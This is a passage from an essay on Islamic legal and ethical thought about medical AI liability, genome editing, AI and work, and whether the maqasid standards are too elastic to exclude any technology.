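Doctors who use such systems are often unsure about their legal liability. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, clinicians report that Jordanian law does not settle who is liable. One psychiatrist said the gap "makes every AI-assisted decision feel like standing on sand".

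Ghaly addressed the problem in *Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), published in a legal handbook. He expects the older requirements to remain: God must permit the treatment, the patient must consent and the doctor must be competent. He would hold medical teams, licensing institutions and developers liable as well as the individual doctor.

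Premodern Islamic law gave doctors some protection. According to *Medical Liability in Medieval Islamic Law and Practice*, the Ḥanafīs held other hired workers liable for damage to what they handled, but exempted a medical practitioner who had permission and followed accepted procedure. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 142 (8/15) Doctors' Liability* (2004) lists more conditions. For example, a doctor is liable if he is unlicensed, doesn't know his field, acts without permission, deceives the patient or makes a mistake that his peers would not make.

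The radiologist's liability thus depends largely on what other radiologists would have done. If a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour, she is liable whatever the software reported, and she could face criminal penalties if the mistake was gross. If most of her colleagues would have missed it too, she probably isn't liable on this ground. Secular law is similar, as *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible when AI only assists. It adds that doctors might one day be negligent for ignoring an accurate AI tool. The academy's standard could shift in the same way, because it depends on what peers do.

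The radiologist may not know how the system reached its result. WISH does not count this as ignorance, because nobody can access that information, but it expects her to know how well the system works and to explain its limits to patients. This seems reasonable, as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But if she cannot check the software's reasoning, she has more reason to read the scan carefully herself.

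Liability also depends on consent and licensing. If the device was unlicensed and nobody had properly informed the patient, WISH would hold the doctor liable. If the patient had agreed to treatment by a doctor he knew to be inexperienced with the device, liability would depend on an old disagreement among jurists. Most hold an incompetent doctor liable even when the patient knows of the incompetence, while others think liability comes from deceiving the patient.

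Under the academy's resolution, a medical institution is liable for injuries caused by its failure to meet its commitments or by unnecessary instructions. The hospital would be liable if it had promised two radiologists for every scan but provided only one, or if it had told staff to accept the software's results to save time. The head of a medical team shares liability for a member's mistake if he guided or supervised the team badly.

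WISH suggests that liability for a licensed device may pass to the authority that approved it, and cites the academy's support for corporate liability. But the academy's resolution covers only medical institutions and their own failures, and a regulator that tested the device properly has not failed.

**The developer.** The resolution doesn't mention developers either, but it quotes a rule that could make them liable. Under this rule, a person who directly causes an injury is liable before a person who causes it indirectly, unless the indirect cause "proves to be worthier of assuming" liability. The radiologist signed the report, so a court would consider her liability first. The developer might be liable instead if it had trained the system only on European patients and sold it in the Gulf without testing it there. WISH would consider holding designers liable for design errors and data scientists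 for unjustified bias.

The case against the developer becomes stronger if the hospital lets the system clear scans without a radiologist, because no doctor checks the result before a patient is harmed. Ghaly told The Muslim News that courts may see malpractice cases in which the responsible party is a data scientist or a programmer. In his view, greater autonomy can change which person is responsible for an error, but it cannot make the machine responsible.

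Even a good system misses some tumours, so a patient can be harmed when nobody has done anything wrong. The developer may have disclosed the error rate, the hospital may have supervised its staff properly, and the radiologist may have read the scan as carefully as her peers would. Under the academy's rules, it seems no one would then be liable and the patient would bear the loss. WISH recommends collective liability for medical teams, institutions and developers, but this would help the patient only if the law no longer required proof of fault.

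The academy also recommended studying how the *ʿāqila* might work today. The *ʿāqila* was the group, traditionally a man's male relatives, that jointly paid compensation when he killed someone by accident. A fund to which hospitals and developers had to contribute could similarly compensate the patient and his family.

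## Risk, benefit and precaution

Rules of liability apply after someone has been hurt, but jurists also have to decide in advance whether people may use a new technology. Much of their recent experience with this question comes from genetics, which Muslim scholars and scientists have debated together since the early 1990s. Ghaly has written a history of those debates, and his work on AI uses some of the same reasoning.

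### How jurists judge a new technology

A jurist first asks what the technology is for, because one of the main legal maxims makes the purpose of an act decisive. The jurist then estimates the likely benefits and harms and identifies which of the maqāṣid they affect. A treatment for dementia, for example, helps protect the intellect, but if it bankrupts the patient's family, it damages their property.

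When benefits and harms conflict, further maxims help to rank them. Muhsin, Awang and Chin list four in *Ethical Considerations in Human Genome Editing* (2024), an essay that CILE published on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Preventing harm comes before gaining a benefit. Nobody should remove one harm by causing another. People should accept a smaller harm to prevent a greater one, as when a surgeon amputates a gangrenous foot. And one person may have to bear an injury to spare the public, as when a traveller with an infectious disease must stay in quarantine. The second maxim presumably rules out only harms at least as bad as the one they remove, since otherwise it would forbid the amputation.

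Jurists may also forbid something harmless in itself because it tends to lead to harm. They call this blocking the means (*sadd al-dharāʾiʿ*). The reformer Rashīd Riḍā, who died in 1935, explained the traditional ban on statues this way, since people had once worshipped them. He concluded that the ban no longer applied where the danger of worship had gone. On his reasoning, a precaution needs evidence of a present danger.

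These rules don't settle what to do when the facts are missing. That depends on whether the burden of proof falls on the people who want to use the technology or on those who object to it. *Islamic Ethics and the Genome Question* (Ghaly, 2019) describes a dispute over this at a 1998 symposium held by the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences, a body founded in Kuwait. The Kuwaiti scholar ʿAjīl al-Nashmī wanted to prohibit everything connected with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map human genes, unless strong arguments justified an exception. He reasoned that the project called for particular caution because it affected human offspring. He made an exception for gene therapy on body cells because it treats disease and protects life.

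ʿAbd al-Sattār Abū Ghudda, a Syrian scholar, started from the opposite presumption, that people may use what God has created unless there is evidence against it. He argued that the expected benefits were necessities, not luxuries, and that regulation could control the harms.

As Ghaly points out, Abū Ghudda's presumption is the usual one in fiqh. Al-Nashmī's paper was also lopsided, with less than a page on benefits and about ten on harms such as cancer, genetic discrimination and loss of privacy. He was wary because he distrusted the Western institutions that led the research and thought Muslim countries had no power to steer it. But the symposium's final recommendations followed Abū Ghudda's position. Muḥammad Raʾfat ʿUthmān, an Egyptian scholar, had at first wanted Muslim scientists to stay out of the research until scientists in the West had shown it was safe. He changed his mind, and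 in a 2009 book he dismissed the fear of genetic discrimination as unjustified.

Participants also disagreed about how much evidence is enough. ʿAbd al-Majīd Qaṭma, a physician in Britain, wanted to wait until they were completely sure about the harms of gene therapy. ʿAbd Allāh Bin Bayya, a Mauritanian scholar, thought a fatwa required certainty or a strong probability. Qaṭma's standard would rule out most medicines, since some side effects appear only after many people have taken a drug. Bin Bayya's is workable, but scholars would still have to agree on how strong the probability must be.

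### Genome editing

Genome editing lets scientists remove or alter a chosen stretch of DNA. In *Islamic Ethical Perspectives on Human Genome Editing*, a 2019 article for Issues in Science and Technology, Ghaly explains that the Islamic judgment depends mainly on which cells doctors edit and why.

When doctors edit bone marrow cells in a patient with β-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, the change affects only that patient. Ghaly reports that this raises no serious ethical concern if the patient consents and the doctors weigh the risks rigorously and protect the patient's privacy. Some scholars would allow it only if other treatments cannot work, because the technique is new.

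The doctors might instead edit an embryo so that she does not pass the disease on. Her descendants could then inherit the change, along with any mistake. According to Ghaly, most scholars don't object in principle to such germline editing, but want a temporary halt to its use in treatment because they are unsure that it is safe and effective. They allow research to continue, including on embryos left over from fertility treatment, because most of them don't think an embryo has the moral status of a human being before it implants in the womb.

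These scholars also seem to think that parents can consent on behalf of later generations, as a guardian does for a child. Ghaly doubts this, because a guardian's authority may cover specific decisions about his own children, but a genetic edit can affect many generations of their descendants. Better safety data could end the temporary halt without resolving this doubt.

When parents want a taller or cleverer child, scholars disagree about human nature. Some think it can be improved and that God gave people the knowledge to do so. Others cite a verse in which God creates man "in the best of molds", and would limit medicine to treating disease and restoring health. The three main international bodies in which religious scholars and scientists deliberate together take the second view.

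Ghaly reports both views of enhancement without choosing between them. Muhsin and colleagues prohibit any edit for intelligence, height or complexion as tampering with God's creation, but they are less consistent about heritable changes. They forbid any technology that passes altered traits to the next generation, yet later write that germline editing would help to protect offspring if scientists can show that it is safe and effective. They may mean that the prohibition is temporary, which would bring them close to the majority that Ghaly describes. But they derive the prohibition from a maxim about custom, and safety data alone would not change a community's customs.

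The line between treatment and enhancement is also uncertain. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison after using CRISPR to produce twins resistant to HIV, which one parent had. Muhsin and colleagues object that he had no ethical approval and that nobody had properly informed the parents of the risks. They accept preventing disease as a legitimate purpose. Yet a scholar who limits medicine to restoring health could call resistance to a virus an enhancement, and would then have to explain why vaccination is different. Ghaly acknowledges that Islamic deliberations have not yet paid enough attention to borderline cases.

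In another chapter of the genome volume, al-Khatib questions the procedure as a whole. He complains that jurists treat technology as a neutral instrument and ask only whether people use it well. He draws on Jürgen Habermas, who feared that designing a child's genes would give parents a new kind of power over her. A daughter whose parents pushed her towards music can reject their plans when she grows up, but she cannot undo a genome they chose for her. Elizabeth Fenton replies to Habermas that parents and children have never been equals.

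Fenton's reply weakens the claim that genetic choice would create inequality where there was none, but it does not resolve al-Khatib's worry about method. A jurist who assesses one treatment at a time could approve every step without considering their combined effect on relations between generations. Al-Khatib suggests that scholars may need theology as well as jurisprudence to recognise that effect.

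### Ghaly on AI and work

In his 2023 article on AI and work in *The Journal of Ethics*, Ghaly describes three components of the Islamic "moral world" of work: work is good in itself, a person's profession must be religiously permissible, and workers should have good relations with everyone involved.

He draws on several disciplines for the first component. Theologians taught that God provides for every creature but that people still have to make an effort, as birds and ants do. Jurists require people who can work to support themselves and their dependants. Some Sufis objected that earning a living showed a lack of trust in God. Al-Muḥāsibī, a ninth-century Sufi, replied that trust belongs to the heart, and that the Prophet and his Companions had always worked.

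Ghaly infers that nobody should plan for a society in which machines do the work and people are idle, even if the machines make everyone richer. A state payment might replace a courier's wages, but on this view the courier would still have lost something good.

Ghaly has little objection to AI that assists workers. If software takes over a doctor's routine tasks, she can spend more time with her patients, which serves the Islamic ideal of excellence (*iḥsān*). He worries more about AI that replaces workers. Receptionists, proofreaders and couriers are unlikely to get the new jobs in machine learning, so they would be worse off even if the economy as a whole did well. In Islamic ethics, he writes, responsibility increases with power, and people with less power deserve more protection. Displaced workers should therefore have financial support while they are out of work, though this would not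 meet their need for meaningful work.

Ghaly nevertheless considers these harms circumstantial and compares AI with printing. Scribes in eighteenth-century Istanbul, who numbered between 20,000 and 90,000, marched to the graveyard with a coffin full of writing tools to protest against the new presses. Some scholars issued fatwas against printing religious books, but Muslim scholars eventually called it a blessed practice. The example shows that religious opinion can change once a technology has proved useful. It is less reassuring about livelihoods, because Ghaly does not say what became of the scribes.

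The second component is relevant to the fatwas that liken humanoid robots to idols. Some come from the website Islamweb. Its muftis also object to robots shaped like animals, and they advise an engineer who has to build one to leave out an essential part, such as the head. Most premodern jurists forbade statues of humans and animals.

Ghaly thinks automata, machines that follow a set sequence of movements by themselves, are a better comparison. Shihāb al-Dīn al-Qarāfī, a thirteenth-century jurist, accepted the ban on statues but built automata. He had heard of one with a human figure that wished the sultan a happy morning at the time of the dawn prayer. He made a similar machine and added a second human figure, a lion and two birds, but he could not get it to speak.

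Ghaly knows of no controversy over al-Qarāfī's hobby, though he adds that the legal literature still needs a thorough search. Even so, al-Qarāfī, a prominent jurist, evidently saw no contradiction between banning statues and building moving figures. The comparison is weaker for modern AI because his machines imitated bodies, not minds. Ghaly accepts that robots that also resemble humans in their thinking may raise stronger religious concerns.

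On the third component, relations with others, Ghaly classes AI systems as property without a soul, in line with his view of their moral status. Jurists ranked such property below animals, so the crew of a sinking ship should throw valuable goods overboard before any animal. By the same ranking, an expensive robot would be thrown overboard before a donkey. People should still treat robots well as part of becoming virtuous, because the Prophet taught that excellence applies to all things.

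Ghaly concludes that the Islamic tradition contains no insurmountable barrier to AI at work, as long as people take precautions to protect the moral values of work. An employer could learn from him which workers to worry about, but he does not specify how many lost jobs would make a particular system unacceptable.

### The AI risks these authors discuss

Ghaly's main concern in the article is harm to workers through unemployment and idleness. He also considers religious dangers, including idolatry, the imitation of God's creation and a robot leading prayer. Speakers at CILE's winter school had raised concerns about biased data and the weakening of the mufti's personal role. CILE's call for papers on war mentioned AI weapons.

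Ghaly's article does not discuss people losing control of AI systems or those systems causing a catastrophe. He lists killer robots among machines already at work, and later counts defending one's country among the benefits robots can provide.

Catastrophe comes up in the debates about genetics. At the 1998 symposium, Bin Bayya compared biology with nuclear research, which had led to the atomic bomb, and feared that biology might lead humanity to destroy itself. ʿAbd Allāh Bāsalāma, a Saudi gynaecologist, argued that nothing happens without God's will, so people should not worry about the ruin of the human race. His argument would make every precaution pointless, including the quarantines that jurists supported during the pandemic. It also resembles the Sufi case against working. Al-Muḥāsibī's answer to that case, that people can trust God and still act, applies here too.

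Al-Khatib asks whether ethical limits are necessary to keep technology under human control. He and Bin Bayya were discussing biotechnology, not AI.

### Whether the standards are too elastic

Maqāṣid and maṣlaḥa are such broad ideas that a jurist might use them to approve almost anything. The CRISPR essay gives this objection some support. Muhsin and colleagues argue that CRISPR can serve all six objectives on their list, which adds dignity to the usual five. They say it serves religion because healing people can bring them closer to God, and property because it costs less than older editing methods. Many useful inventions would pass such tests, but so might a cheap system of mass surveillance, since it could also protect life and property.

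Scholars who apply the same maxims do sometimes conclude against a practice. *Islamic Perspectives on Polygenic Testing and Selection of IVF Embryos* objects to choosing embryos for traits such as intelligence because doing so saves no life, prevents no disability and may waste couples' money. This conclusion depends on taking "protection of the intellect" to mean preventing damage to it. Another jurist could read the phrase more broadly and argue for the practice because it may produce a cleverer child.

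In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, Ezieddin Elmahjub (2023) proposes an approach to AI that allows for this kind of disagreement. He thinks debate about AI ethics, including autonomy, privacy, fairness and transparency, has been mainly Western, and he wants ethical benchmarks that draw on more than one tradition. His Islamic contribution relies on maṣlaḥa, which he defines as an ethical state of affairs in harmony with God's will. He finds two interpretations of it in Islamic thought. One judges an act by the welfare it produces, and can support building AI infrastructure to maximise benefit. The other is based on duty, and can support refusing to decide by such calculations alone.

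A health ministry might want to train a diagnostic system on every citizen's medical records without asking permission. A scholar who reasons from welfare could approve because the system would save lives, while one who reasons from duty could object because patients had entrusted the records to their doctors for their own care. Elmahjub's account allows both arguments. This describes the tradition honestly, but a benchmark has to exclude some systems, and a ministry that wanted to go ahead could choose the argument from welfare.

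Amana Raquib, who teaches at the Institute of Business Administration in Karachi, criticised the proposal in *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), published in the same journal, *Philosophy and Technology*. Elmahjub replied with *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*, which acknowledges that she raised fundamental concerns about his concepts and methods. He groups them into four areas: his interpretation of maṣlaḥa, the interdisciplinary understanding of AI, the representation of standard Islamic values and the use of jurisprudence to assess AI.

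Raquib has lectured on using the maqāṣid to develop AI that benefits people, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Tech on Earth Features Dr. Amana Raquib on 'Islam and Postmodern Technology'*. In the interview it describes, she doubted that she could help designers with a single technology in isolation, because each belongs to a web of technologies and people develop them within a framework of values. Her view is close to al-Khatib's complaint about neutral instruments. Applying her view would make approval harder, since the health ministry would have to defend its whole data-collection system as well as the diagnoses, and it would give people more to disagree about.

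Muslims have no supreme religious court to settle such disagreements. *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients* attributes contradictory answers in Islamic bioethics partly to this. In the genetics debates, some of the firmest answers came from specific rules. Most scholars forbid couples from using another person's reproductive cells, however much they want a child, because doing so would disturb lineage. If jurists have fewer specific rules that apply to AI, their conclusions will depend more on how they define benefit and harm.

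They could limit this freedom by agreeing on standards of evidence before they consider a particular case. In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) draw a general framework for AI from fiqh. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) makes a narrower proposal, a doctrine of "computational *bayyina*", or legal proof. The doctrine would specify when a machine-generated probability is sufficient evidence, how much weight it carries and what adjustments caution requires. For example, if software estimated a 97 per cent chance that an unresponsive patient was dead, the doctors would know in advance whether that was enough to switch off the ventilator.
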